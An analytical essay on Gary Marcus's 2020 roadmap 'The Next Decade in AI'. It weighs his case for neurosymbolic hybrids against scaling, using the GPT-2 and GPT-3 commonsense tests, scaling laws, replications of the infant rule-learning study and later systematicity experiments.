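# Gary Marcus's 2020 roadmap "The Next Decade in AI" and its case against scaling alone

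## Why Marcus argued in 2020 that scaling would not be enough

*The Next Decade in AI* is a February 2020 paper by the American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus on what artificial intelligence would need to become reliable. It appeared when GPT-2, OpenAI's text generator, was attracting wide attention. Many researchers then expected further progress to come mainly from scaling, which means adding parameters, training data and computation to a model while keeping the method much the same. Marcus argued that scaling alone would produce systems that were often right but never dependable, and that the field should combine neural networks with techniques from symbolic AI, an older tradition.

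Marcus had been making versions of this argument for more than twenty years. In *Rethinking eliminative connectionism* (1998) and his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he argued that people apply general rules to arbitrary new items, and that the neural networks then popular in psychology could not learn to do so beyond the range of their training examples. *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) applied the criticism to modern systems and listed ten weaknesses, including their need for large amounts of data and poor transfer to slightly changed tasks. It cited an experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang added distracting sentences to the passages that sixteen question-answering models had to read, which reduced the models' mean accuracy from 75% to 36%.

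### Neural networks and symbolic AI

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units. Each unit holds a number, and each connection between units has a weight that multiplies the number passing along it. Input units represent things like pixels or words, output units represent the answer, and there are one or more hidden layers between them. The weights usually start at random values. During training, a program feeds in an example, compares the output with the desired one, and uses an algorithm called backpropagation to work out how each weight contributed to the error. It then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over the whole set of examples, often many times. Nobody writes down the rule that connects inputs to outputs. The range of cases the examples cover is called the training distribution.

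A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) and learned from 40 gigabytes of web text. To write a story, it predicted a word, added it to the text and predicted again.

In classical symbolic AI, programmers write the rules themselves. These rules rely on symbol manipulation, which Marcus reduces to four ingredients: variables, the instances they can take, bindings that tie a variable to an instance, and operations over variables. The rule y = x + 2 gives the right answer for any number bound to x, including numbers no one has tried. Programs can also use symbol manipulation to keep records. SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd described in 1971, stored the positions and properties of a set of blocks, updated them as the blocks moved, and reasoned over them to answer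 questions. Marcus concedes that operations over variables do not explain how a system could learn anything.

### The case for scale

Marcus opposed a view that Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, had set out in a short, widely read essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton looked back over seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the end. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of chess. Computer Go followed the same pattern twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract, and in vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed edge detectors. Sutton accepted that human knowledge and computation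 need not conflict, but thought that in practice they compete for researchers' time, and that built-in knowledge helps at first but later holds progress back.

Marcus answered that these examples come from closed-ended domains. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a speech recognizer maps sounds onto a limited set of categories, but common sense has no such boundary. His counterexample was the Apollo 13 mission, whose crew had to solve an air-filter problem on a damaged spacecraft while running out of air. No one could have practised for that one-off situation a million times. The objection weakens Sutton's induction but doesn't refute it, because successes in closed domains don't settle whether the same approach will work in open ones.

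A quantitative case for scale had appeared a few weeks earlier, and Marcus's paper does not discuss it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and measured their loss, a score for prediction error. For each piece of text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually came next, averaged over the test text. With enough data and training, the loss L depended on the number of parameters N by a simple power law:

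L(N) = (Nc / N)^0.076, with Nc ≈ 8.8 × 10¹³

At 1.5 billion parameters, the size of GPT-2, the formula gives a loss of about 2.30. A tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, reducing it to 1.93. The probability the model typically (geometric mean) assigns to the correct next piece of text then rises from about 10% to about 14%. The gain is predictable, but halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters. Kaplan and colleagues found no sign of deviation from the trend within the range they tested, and they advised using most of any extra computation for larger models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces GPT-3 and its contemporaries to that advice.

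A lower loss does not by itself show that a system is reliable, because the loss is an average over all the text. Only a few words in a long document depend on keeping track of who has what, or where something is, so a model can lower its average loss considerably while still getting those words wrong. Kaplan and colleagues called for research into whether lower loss would improve performance on language tasks, and they suspected that smooth improvement in loss might hide abrupt gains in ability. They also found that as models improved on the collection of web text they were trained on, they improved on books and Wikipedia too, which counts against the idea that larger networks merely memorize. But those collections are still ordinary English prose, and Marcus was worried about new kinds of cases.

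### What Marcus meant by robust

Marcus set a target he considered modest: robust AI, which need not be superhuman. Such a system applies what it knows to a wide range of problems systematically and reliably, combines knowledge from several sources, and transfers what it learns from one setting to another, as one would expect of "an ordinary adult". He contrasted this with narrow intelligence, such as a chess program that cannot cope with a board of a different size, and with what he called pointillistic intelligence, which succeeds in many cases but fails unpredictably in others that look much the same. For example, an image classifier of the time generally recognized school buses but missed one lying on its side on a snowy road. By this definition, a high average score does not make a system robust, because a user cannot tell beforehand which cases will fail.

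His explanation for such patchiness starts from a deliberately tiny problem. A network receives a four-digit binary number and must return the same number, the identity function f(x) = x. The training pairs include 0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100, each matched with itself. All of them are even, so the last digit is always 0. Marcus reports typical results for a multilayer perceptron, the textbook network with an input layer, hidden units and an output layer:

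| Input | Relation to the training pairs | Typical human answer | Typical network answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0110 | new, even | 0110 | 0110 |
| 1110 | new, even | 1110 | 1110 |
| 0011 | new, odd | 0011 | 0010 |
| 1001 | new, odd | 1001 | 1000 |
| 1111 | new, odd | 1111 | 1110 |

The cause is how training changes weights. Backpropagation adjusts the weight on a connection in proportion to the error signal at the receiving unit multiplied by the activity of the sending unit. The last input unit is 0 in every training pair, so this product is always 0 for the weights leading out of it, and they keep their starting values. The last output unit should also be 0 every time, so training adjusts its incoming weights to keep it off. Each output unit has its own incoming weights, so training the first three to copy a digit does not train the fourth to do the same. Marcus found in 1998 that adding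 hidden layers, or more units per layer, did not solve the problem.

Marcus points out in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*, that the answer 1110 fits such training data, so the network has made no logical mistake. People instead treat every digit alike, as a computer's copy instruction does, and he took this as a sign that the mind works with variables. In support, he cited his experiments with seven-month-old infants, who listened for two minutes to syllables in a pattern such as ABB and then distinguished that pattern from another when both used new syllables.

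### GPT-2, the dry cleaning and the frogs

Marcus saw the same unreliability in GPT-2. He gave it a text in which someone had dropped clothes off at the dry cleaner's the day before and had not yet picked them up, and asked where the clothes were. GPT-2 continued with "at my mom's house." In another test, six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join. GPT-2 put the number of frogs at seventeen instead of seven. Both answers were the right kind, a place and a number, but incorrect.

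Marcus gave many more examples of failures in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (2020), an essay for the online magazine The Gradient. When Facebook's chief AI scientist attributed the first failures to a quirk with numbers, Marcus replied with tests about people, objects and places, and GPT-2 failed most of those too. Its answers also changed between attempts. When the prompt said that a man came from Delphi, in Greece, GPT-2 gave his language as Greek, Latin and Coptic Arabic on successive tries. Because Marcus chose the examples, they show that GPT-2 can fail in these ways but give little evidence of how often it does. The essay does report one rate, an accuracy of about 20.6% on a pilot benchmark that Marcus had presented in December 2019.

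Marcus attributed GPT-2's errors to its lack of a record of entities and what happens to them over time. A video game stores each character's location, health and possessions and updates them during play. Readers do something similar when they follow a story. Some linguists call this process discourse update, and Marcus called the resulting record a cognitive model. GPT-2 has no component explicitly built to do this, and Marcus wrote in the 2020 paper that without structured internal models, AI systems "will forever resemble GPT-2". OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever had said that perfectly predicting the next word would amount to understanding. Marcus replied that prediction is only one part of comprehension, and that people readily understand sentences they could never have predicted.

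### From a small network to Transformers

The step from four binary digits to GPT-2 is the weakest part of the argument. GPT-2 is a Transformer, a type of network introduced in 2017. It turns each word or symbol into a list of numbers and uses a mechanism called attention to bring in information from other positions. It also applies the same weights at every position, whereas the perceptron's problem came from having separate weights for each one. If GPT-2 read the binary digits one by one, it would learn about the symbol 1 from the first three places, and the weights adjusted there would also apply to the fourth. It might still learn that the last digit is always 0, since it also has information about position, but nothing in its design forces that outcome. The perceptron's problem does fully return for a symbol that never occurs in training, because no learning signal reaches the numbers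 that represent it.

Marcus concedes part of this in his fifth footnote, where he writes that success or failure at a given generalization depends heavily on how one sets up the problem and represents the inputs. The clearest case is in his own 2001 chapter. If a single input unit represents the whole number as a quantity, one connection with a weight of 1 computes the identity function for every number. With one unit per digit, a network can represent the identity function but need not learn it. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) likewise concludes that the encoding and the training procedure determine whether a learning algorithm extends a rule of sameness to unfamiliar items. The example therefore proves that a network can master its training data without acquiring the rule a person would see in them, but not that all networks must do so.

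GPT-2's failures are also not clearly of the same type. Forty gigabytes of web text would include dry cleaners and small numbers, so the idea that GPT-2 lacks a record of entities is a separate hypothesis, based on GPT-2's behaviour rather than on the perceptron. Supporters of scaling can also reply that enough data would bring almost every case inside the training distribution. Marcus had conceded in 2018 that with infinite data and computation there might be little need for any other technique, so the disagreement is about how close a finite collection of text can come to that limit.

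The main experimental reply came three years later in *Nature*. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) addressed an older form of the challenge. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn had argued in 1988 that anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John", and that nothing about neural networks would lead us to expect this. Lake and Baroni had themselves reported severe failures of this kind in earlier networks. For the 2023 paper, they trained an ordinary Transformer specifically to recombine what it had learned.

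They invented a small language whose sentences stand for rows of coloured circles. Four words name colours, so "dax" might mean red and "wif" green. Three more words are operations. "Fep" repeats the preceding colour three times, so "dax fep" means red red red. Another word places one colour on both sides of a second, and the last reverses the order of its two neighbours. Twenty-five people studied 14 examples and then interpreted 10 new instructions, some longer than any they had seen. The network, which had only 1.4 million parameters, was first trained on 100,000 such puzzles, each with its own randomly generated rules. Its weights stayed fixed during the test, so it had to infer the new language from the examples in its input.

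People gave the exact answer 80.7% of the time and the network 82.4%. On the longer outputs the figures were 72.5% and 77.8%. When the researchers took the network's single best answer instead of sampling from its probabilities, the best of ten training runs got everything right. This perfect score is a stronger result than the close match with people, because Lake and Baroni had deliberately mixed human-like errors into the training answers at about the rate that people make them. The method also worked on SCAN, a standard test of translating commands into actions. A conventionally trained Transformer failed 99% of the items that used the newly introduced verb "jump" in combinations, and the new procedure cut the error rate to 0.22%.

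A standard network with no added symbolic machinery can recombine known parts in new ways, which is more than one would expect from Marcus's early work. But Lake and Baroni report that its error rate was 100% on the SCAN items that called for longer outputs than those in training, and also on three types of new sentence structure in a second benchmark. They conclude that their method succeeds when the new puzzle as a whole resembles the practice puzzles. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports a similar success on a different task, again after practice on a family of related problems.

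Later studies found even tighter limits. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, calculated that 179 of the 200 validation puzzles used combinations of operations that had already occurred in training, if one ignores which word names which operation. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, gave the network trained on error-free answers 100 new instructions in the original test language and varied which words stood for which colours. It interpreted 51 of them correctly under every assignment and 25 under none. They then replaced "repeat three times" with other numbers of repetitions. The practice puzzles had contained only operations that produce between two and eight circles, and the network could not learn to repeat a colour nine times. It also could not learn to repeat a colour once, which is the identity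 function. When Goodale and Mascarenhas retrained it without any rules of length four, it could not reliably handle four repetitions, despite practice with shorter and longer ones. They did not test people on these variants, but they strongly doubt that people would fail in the same way.

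## The four steps he proposed and the forecasts attached to them

"The Next Decade in AI" proposes four research steps in this order: a hybrid architecture, large-scale knowledge, reasoning and cognitive models. Marcus put cognitive models, the record of entities that GPT-2 lacked, last because a system would have to reason to build them. Reasoning would need knowledge, and much of that knowledge is too general to express without variables, so the hybrid architecture comes first.

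### Hybrid architecture

Symbol manipulation is attractive because its operations also work for cases no one has tried. A trained arithmetic system that Marcus mentions, by contrast, could add six ones together but not seven. Variables also make it possible to build tree structures, such as folders within folders.

Because symbol manipulation does not explain learning, Marcus wanted neurosymbolic hybrids, which combine it with a trained neural network. He and the psychologist Steven Pinker had proposed something similar in 1992 to explain how children learn the English past tense. In their account, a rule adds "-ed" to any verb stem, including newly invented ones, while a network-like memory supplies irregular forms such as "sang".

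His best-known evidence that people have such machinery comes from experiments with infants. In *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants*, Marcus (1999) and three co-authors played synthetic speech to 16 babies. Some heard three-syllable sentences with an ABA pattern, such as "ga ti ga", and others heard ABB sentences, such as "ga ti ti". The babies then heard new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" or "wo fe fe", from a speaker behind a flashing light. They looked at the light for an average of 9.0 seconds when the pattern was unfamiliar and 6.3 seconds when it was familiar, and 15 of the 16 showed this preference. A second experiment ruled out cues from the types of consonant. A third compared AAB with ABB, so merely noticing a doubled syllable would not help, and all 16 babies in it preferred the unfamiliar pattern.

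Since the test syllables were new, the babies could not have relied on how often one syllable followed another. A simple recurrent network, then a popular model of language learning, failed to distinguish the patterns because it adjusts its weights for each word independently, much as the perceptron did for each binary digit. Marcus and his co-authors proposed that infants have one mechanism that tracks statistics and another that manipulates variables.

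The infant study, which Marcus described as some of the most compelling evidence for symbols in the mind, is much weaker evidence now than it seemed in 2020. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, repeated the experiment with the original recordings and 96 babies in four Dutch laboratories, and found no difference in looking times. Visser, Geambașu and colleagues (2025), in *ManyBabies 3*, tested 839 infants in 30 laboratories and found strong statistical evidence of no effect. An earlier meta-analysis of more than 60 studies found an overall effect, but the results varied widely and showed signs of publication bias. Even a solid effect would not establish how infants generalize the pattern. Alhama and Zuidema (2019), in a review of computational models of the experiment, distinguish generalizing a pattern from the specific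 theory that infants store it as an algebraic rule. Marcus has other evidence for symbols in the mind, such as adults' ability to extend patterns in their language to foreign sounds.

For engineering, working hybrid systems matter more than evidence from infants, and Marcus could point to several. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, searches a tree of possible moves and replies, using neural networks to estimate the value of the positions it reaches. The tree is symbolic, and the networks play worse without it. The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, from researchers at MIT and IBM, answers questions about pictures of simple shapes. Its neural networks pick out the objects and learn what words like "red" and "cube" look like. The system then translates each question into a short program, such as "find the red objects, then count them", and runs it on the objects. According to TechTalks' *The case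 for hybrid artificial intelligence*, a review of Marcus's paper, the system achieved impressive accuracy with much less training data, and its results were explainable.

However, Go and pictures of simple shapes are closed domains, and Marcus had rejected Sutton's examples, including Go, for that reason. Google Search supports Marcus's case better because it combines neural networks with a symbolic graph of facts and has to handle questions about anything. But its main job is to retrieve information, which takes much less understanding than he was asking for.

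### Large-scale knowledge

A hybrid architecture can represent general knowledge but doesn't supply it. The databases of 2020 were good at specific facts, such as that Frankfort is the capital of Kentucky. Marcus wanted them to also include general knowledge such as "if a bottle breaks, its contents may escape", which applies to any bottle and any contents. Such knowledge is causal and has exceptions. It is also hard to collect from the web, because writers rarely state what their readers already know.

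His worked example is that the water in a tea kettle with its lid on can only come out of the spout. (GPT-2's suggestions included the top half of the kettle.) In 2017, Davis, Marcus and Frazier-Logue, in *Commonsense Reasoning about Containers using Radically Incomplete Information*, published a set of logical axioms from which a machine might derive facts like this. None of the axioms mentions kettles. In outline, the argument goes as follows:

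1. A closed container completely surrounds a cavity. The kettle and lid do this except at the spout, so the reasoner adds an imaginary cork there.
2. Objects move continuously. If water is inside the cavity at one time and outside it later, it must have crossed the boundary somewhere.
3. Two objects cannot overlap, so the water did not pass through the kettle or the lid.
4. The cork is only a region of space, so nothing stops the water there. It must have left by the spout.

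The cork isn't an object, but it has to move when somebody picks up the kettle. Davis and his co-authors therefore give both the cork and the kettle what they call a history, a function that assigns a region of space to each moment. Slice(T, H) is the region that history H occupies at time T. Water is harder to represent, and the theory has to treat it as a collection of drops, each a separate object.

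A reasoner of this kind needs very little information. It can ignore the kettle's exact shape and how someone carries it, and a valid proof stays valid whatever else turns out to be true. A physics simulation, by contrast, would need the shape and position of every grain to predict that sand will stay inside a closed can when someone shakes it. Davis and colleagues used a theorem prover called SPASS to check five sample inferences. These did not include the kettle, but in one with the same structure, a ball in a walled area had to cross a red region before it could reach a green one.

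The drawback is the amount of work. The theory has 72 axioms and 78 definitions, and it covers little beyond moving things in and out of containers. Proving that an agent can put a small object into an open container and leave it there takes 300 steps. The project took about three person-months, and Davis and colleagues estimated that 200,000 axioms would take 250 person-years, although their figures imply about 330. They admitted that how much of common sense those axioms would cover was "anybody's guess", and they described the theory as "unimplemented, and untested". Five years later, *Physical Reasoning in an Open World* (2022) noted that nobody had implemented the theory in a reasoner and that flexible containers such as string bags remained unexplored.

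Marcus thought a machine should learn most of common sense rather than have people write it all out by hand, but that it should start with built-in frameworks for time, space and causality. A learner that already assumes objects continue to exist when out of sight has fewer hypotheses to consider. He found a precedent in convolution, a deep learning network design that applies the same feature detectors across a whole image. Yann LeCun showed in 1989 that building convolution into a network made it more accurate at recognizing digits.

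Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, debated Marcus in December 2019. He accepted convolution because it takes only "three lines of code", but he was wary of building in much more. Marcus replied that genes specify much of the brain's initial structure, and that computers have room for even more. Convolution shows that the right built-in assumption can help a network learn. But it is a simple assumption about images, so its success is weak evidence that anyone could build in a concept like causality, or that doing so would help as much. Marcus also knew of no system that could learn axioms like those for containers.

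### Reasoning

Knowledge is only useful if a system can draw conclusions from it. No one needs to memorize separately that Plato and Euripides were mortal, because both facts follow from the general truth that all humans are mortal. Marcus thought that AI at the time relied too heavily on memorizing cases or interpolating between them, and that the world is too complex for this to work.

His best example of the alternative was Cyc, a project that Doug Lenat launched in 1984 to write common sense in formal logic. Cyc had taken thousands of person-years, and by Marcus's account most people who knew of it regarded it as a failure. But in 2019 Lenat described what it could do with *Romeo and Juliet*. Cyc had a timeline of what the characters did, knew, intended and expected at each point in the plot. It also had general knowledge, such as that a certain poison kills instantly, or that a dead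 person does not have to marry anyone. A program can use premises like these to work out why Juliet, whose parents want her to marry Paris, takes a drug that makes her appear dead. Marcus considered Cyc's inferences far more sophisticated, and easier to interpret, than anything deep learning had produced.

He also acknowledged that people had translated the play into logic by hand. Cyc had no vision and little ability to handle ordinary language, so it could not have read even a plot summary. The example shows that a program can reason subtly about a story after experts have done the reading, a step that GPT-2 at least attempted. Marcus suspected that Cyc was brittle too, and he was unsure how well it could deal with uncertainty. He thought nobody could tell whether reasoning would need its own breakthrough or would improve by itself until the architecture and the knowledge were in place.

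### Cognitive models

The timeline that Lenat's engineers wrote is a detailed cognitive model. Marcus illustrates the need for one with a simpler story. At noon, a child is alone in a room with a closed jar that contains a cookie. At 12:05 the jar is closed and the cookie is gone. We infer that the child opened the jar, took out the cookie, ate it and closed the jar. The child must have taken the cookie out before eating it or closing the jar, but may have eaten it either before or after closing the jar.

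This inference draws on all the earlier steps. The reasoner has to bind "closed" to the jar at two different times, know that cookies do not leave closed jars on their own, and work out which events must have come first. It can also apply its knowledge of containers to the child, who now contains the cookie.

Marcus argued that systems without such models can do well until something changes. DeepMind's Atari player reached superhuman scores at the bat-and-ball game Breakout without any explicit record of where the bat or ball was. But other researchers found that this kind of system played drastically worse when they moved the bat up by a few pixels. Google's chatbot Meena showed a similar weakness in conversation. It had learned from 341 gigabytes of text, over eight times as much as GPT-2, yet in one exchange it gave the same band as its favourite and its least favourite.

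The unsolved problem was how to derive a cognitive model from text automatically. Facebook's researchers had built networks that answered questions about simple stories. According to Marcus, these networks needed a lot of input for each question, relied heavily on words that the question and answer shared, and did not produce a model that another program could reason over. He thought it would be a major advance if a system could turn a Wikipedia plot summary into the kind of model Cyc's engineers had written, but he knew of very few people who were trying.

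This last step also depends on the others in a way that makes the sequence partly circular. Suppose ripples on a lake look vaguely like a car. They are probably just ripples, since cars don't float, but in a gangster film somebody may have pushed a car into the water. A system therefore has to reason to choose the right model, but it also needs a model to reason with. Researchers could use Marcus's order to decide what to work on first, but they could not finish one step before starting the next.

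### Objections from deep learning

Many researchers objected that symbols are biologically implausible because no one has found them in the brain. Marcus replied that no one can explain how neurons play chess at Garry Kasparov's level either, yet Kasparov's did. People can also learn formal logic and write computer programs, so brains must be able to manipulate symbols to some extent. His last reply, the most useful for engineering, was that machines could manipulate symbols even if brains don't, just as computers use floating-point chips that humans lack.

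Marcus answered the objection that hybrids had failed before by pointing to the working systems described above. He added that many researchers had given up on deep learning in the early 2000s, shortly before it flourished. But elsewhere in the paper he conceded that early hybrids never gained much traction and that their results were not compelling. Critics also said that hybrids could not scale, because the number of possible chains of inference grows too quickly to search. Marcus accepted that this was a real difficulty but noted that no one had proved it insoluble, and he cited Google's Knowledge Graph and large-scale software and hardware verification as partial counterexamples. The Knowledge Graph is weak evidence, because by his own description it mostly holds specific facts rather than common sense.

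Geoffrey Hinton, the best-known opponent of hybrids, compared them to using obsolete gasoline engines in the age of electric cars, and said that European investment in hybrids would be a "huge mistake". In 2015 he had likened symbols to the luminiferous aether, the medium physicists once wrongly believed light needed to travel through. Marcus later recalled in Noema's *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI* that Hinton, LeCun and Bengio also ended a 2015 article in *Nature* by calling for operations on large vectors to replace the rule-based manipulation of symbols. Marcus complained that Hinton had not explained his objection at any length in recent years.

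Bengio gave a more substantial answer. He bet that deep learning could achieve the kind of symbol-like computation that people perform, but on "a substrate very different from GOFAI" (good old-fashioned AI, a nickname for the symbolic tradition). Such a system would share some human limitations, such as coping with only a few levels of nesting, but it could learn, handle uncertainty and avoid the enormous searches that slow down classical programs. On this view, a network could acquire something like variables through training, without anyone having to add them. An essay in the magazine Noema later claimed that everyone working in deep learning agrees that human-like AI must manipulate symbols. The remaining dispute was over Marcus's proposal to build in a separate module for it.

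### The forecasts and the mapping test

The roadmap names components but gives no algorithm for combining them. Marcus acknowledged this, comparing the roadmap to saying that a web browser should be written in a general-purpose programming language: "Great, and true, and ... now what?" He expected the work to take much of the next decade but set no dated milestones. He also proposed no measure of robustness. He called for new benchmarks in the style of the *Romeo and Juliet* example but did not say what score would be good enough or how many odd failures a robust system could have. The paper does contain several forecasts, which can be restated so that evidence could count against them.

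| Forecast | Time limit | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that do not reason over detailed, structured internal models will "forever resemble GPT-2": right about some things but not dependable | None | A dependable system that has no such models |
| More data alone will probably not be enough | None | A model that tracks people and things reliably, when only the amount of training data has changed |
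| Many people will wonder why deep learning avoided symbol manipulation for so long | "Within a few years" | Most researchers still see no need for it several years later |
| Any robust system will be able to bind variables and perform operations over them | None | A robust system with no such mechanism |
| Robust AI will combine learning with operations over variables, structured representations and records for individuals | None | A robust system that lacks one of these |

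The forecast about data is the easiest to test by behaviour, because researchers need only train a system on more text and see whether the failures persist. The first forecast and the last two depend on what is inside the system, which may be hard to determine. For example, OpenAI's robot hand for solving a Rubik's cube used a neural network to handle the cube and a conventional symbolic program, Kociemba's algorithm, to choose the moves. Marcus noted that OpenAI's paper on the hand used the word "neural" 13 times and never used "symbolic" or "hybrid".

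In section 2.1.4, Marcus proposes testing such cases by taking a system that works and finding out whether its components map onto variables, instances, bindings and operations, much as chemistry maps onto physics. If they map perfectly, he counts it as a victory for both neural networks and symbol manipulation, whatever the designers intended. If none of them map, he counts it as a defeat for symbol manipulation. He does not say how to judge a partial or approximate mapping, which seems the most likely result for a large trained network.

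The test is reasonable, because two systems can compute the same answers in different ways. But it means no benchmark score could refute the claim about variable binding. If a neural network performed perfectly, Marcus could reply that it might contain variables no one had found. A failed hybrid would not refute him either, because he says hybrids are necessary for robust AI but not sufficient. To prove him wrong, someone would have to build a robust system and understand it well enough to rule out variable binding. Marcus expected such work to be slow and compared it to the effort to understand the brain.

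Marcus accepts bad behaviour as evidence that a system lacks an internal model, but he would not accept good behaviour as evidence that a system manages without symbols. In a footnote, he considers the suggestion that game-playing networks do have internal models, since some of their internal states correlate with features of the game. He replies that their poor performance in new situations undermines any strong claim of this kind.

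The test also separates two claims that the roadmap tends to treat as one. If an ordinary Transformer developed variable binding just from being larger and trained on more text, Marcus would be right that robust systems need variables but wrong that researchers had to change their approach to get them.

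## From GPT-3 to GPT-4: whether larger models fixed the failures

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, was nearly the experiment needed to test Marcus's forecast about data. It was much the same kind of Transformer as GPT-2, but it had 175 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion and learned from about eleven times as much text. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022), Marcus described it as "pretty much just GPT-2 but bigger". If GPT-2's failures had disappeared in GPT-3, scaling would have been the main reason.

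### The 157 tests

OpenAI did not give Marcus and Ernest Davis access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts in August 2020. Their essay on the results, *GPT-3, Bloviator* (MIT Technology Review, 2020), presented six failures and concluded that GPT-3 was "not a reliable interpreter of the world". They published all 157 tests online in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, scoring 71 answers as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed.

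They also call these totals "essentially meaningless", with good reason. They wrote the prompts to be difficult and tried them first on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They then dropped every prompt that the game handled sensibly, without recording how many they dropped. The list contains near-duplicates, and Summers-Stay ran most prompts at two "temperature" settings. At zero, GPT-3 always gives its most probable continuation. At 0.7, which he preferred, it picks partly at random among likely words. A success rate of 45% on such a list can't be used to predict how GPT-3 would do on ordinary questions.

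In the best-known test, you pour a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks fine, you have a cold and can't smell anything, and you are thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis ran versions of this prompt four times and counted all four answers as failures. They explained that phrases about being thirsty and unable to smell often lead up to a poisoning, so GPT-3 supplied the usual ending without working out whether grape juice is dangerous. When they recast the story as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures, GPT-3 correctly answered that the drink was safe. Marcus and Davis argued against the optimistic reading, that GPT-3 had the knowledge all along, on the grounds that users cannot tell in advance which wording will work. Marcus had made the same complaint about pointillistic intelligence.

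Another test concerns a dining table that is wider than the doorway to the living room. At temperature zero, GPT-3's answer was to remove the door, cut the door in half with a table saw and take away the top half. At the other setting, its answer was to take the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. Their essay printed only the answer with the saw, though it linked to the full list. The same thing happened with a story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette, where GPT-3 produced a sensible answer at one setting and a digression on the history of a cremation company at the other. These pairs are good evidence that GPT-3's answers were unstable, but weaker evidence that it lacked the relevant knowledge.

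### Alexander's rerun

Two years later, the blogger Scott Alexander tried some of the old prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* (2022), he reported that of nine prompts GPT-2 had failed, the new model got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly one marks. One doubtful case was the prompt "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent", which the model completed with "Spanish". Alexander defended this answer because Americans rarely tell each other that they speak fluent English.

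Alexander then tested the new model on the six failures from the Technology Review essay and scored it 4.5 out of six. It suggested taking the legs off the table. It also solved the dry-cleaning problem, which GPT-2 had failed and the first GPT-3 had answered with "I have a lot of clothes." He saw a cycle in which critics find tasks that supposedly require real understanding, a larger model does them, and the critics move on to slightly harder tasks.

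Fifteen prompts are a small sample, and the way Alexander chose them favors the new model. Davis pointed out that a test limited to the old model's failures cannot show where the new model has got worse. The old model might also have answered some of those prompts correctly on a second try. The original GPT-3 had already given acceptable answers to the table and lemonade prompts at its other setting, and these are two of Alexander's four clear successes. When Davis reran the full set, he found a much smaller improvement. There were fewer bizarre answers and some corrections, but some answers got worse. Davis's method was better than Alexander's, although Marcus, who reported the result, gave no figures.

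OpenAI had also tuned the newer GPT-3 on human feedback, so it differed from the original in more than size. Contractors wrote example answers and ranked the system's outputs, and further training rewarded the kind of answer they preferred. A model tuned this way is more likely to treat a prompt as a question with a correct answer and less likely to continue it as a strange story. Alexander's subtitle, "AI Size Solves Flubs", therefore credits size with improvements that may have come from the tuning.

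Marcus also suspected that OpenAI might have added the published examples to its secret training data. Alexander had anticipated this and tried a conceptually similar prompt alongside each original. He reported no sign of cheating. He did not publish those variants, so others cannot check them, but his result makes it unlikely that patches for individual examples explain the whole improvement.

### Old failures and new ones

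In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), Marcus conceded that the chance of a correct answer on any given example had risen, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3. But he saw "zero qualitative change", because new failures were still so easy to find. Researchers had recently found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt improved GPT-3's reasoning. The trick failed on Davis's first attempt, when he asked when Sally's cow, which had died the day before, would be alive again. GPT-3 answered nine months, after listing a few hours for the burial and nine months for the birth of a new cow.

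Marcus offered to bet Alexander that he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning in GPT-4 within a day, provided that OpenAI gave them unrestricted access and the model was basically the same architecture with more data. Alexander declined on Astral Codex Ten because he also expected them to find many failures.

The two predictions are compatible because Alexander's concerned a fixed list of known failures, while Marcus's concerned what a determined critic could find among all possible prompts. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 40% to 1%. It will now answer nearly every prompt on an old list of failures correctly, but a critic who tries a thousand new prompts will still find about ten errors. The system's robustness depends on its error rate and on whether users can predict its errors, and neither man measured those. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report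 2026* (2026) records even more uneven performance much later. A Google model earned a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but on a test of reading analog clocks, the best model was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people.

Marcus and Alexander disagreed mainly about what caused the errors. Marcus thought that GPT-3 lacked a cognitive model of the world and that more text would not supply one. Alexander suspected that enough pattern-matching becomes a world model, in brains as well as in machines. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%, and asked whether she had a world model. Her result illustrates his point that a mind can make silly mistakes without missing a component, though one child is weak evidence. Alexander called himself "close to 50-50" on this theory.

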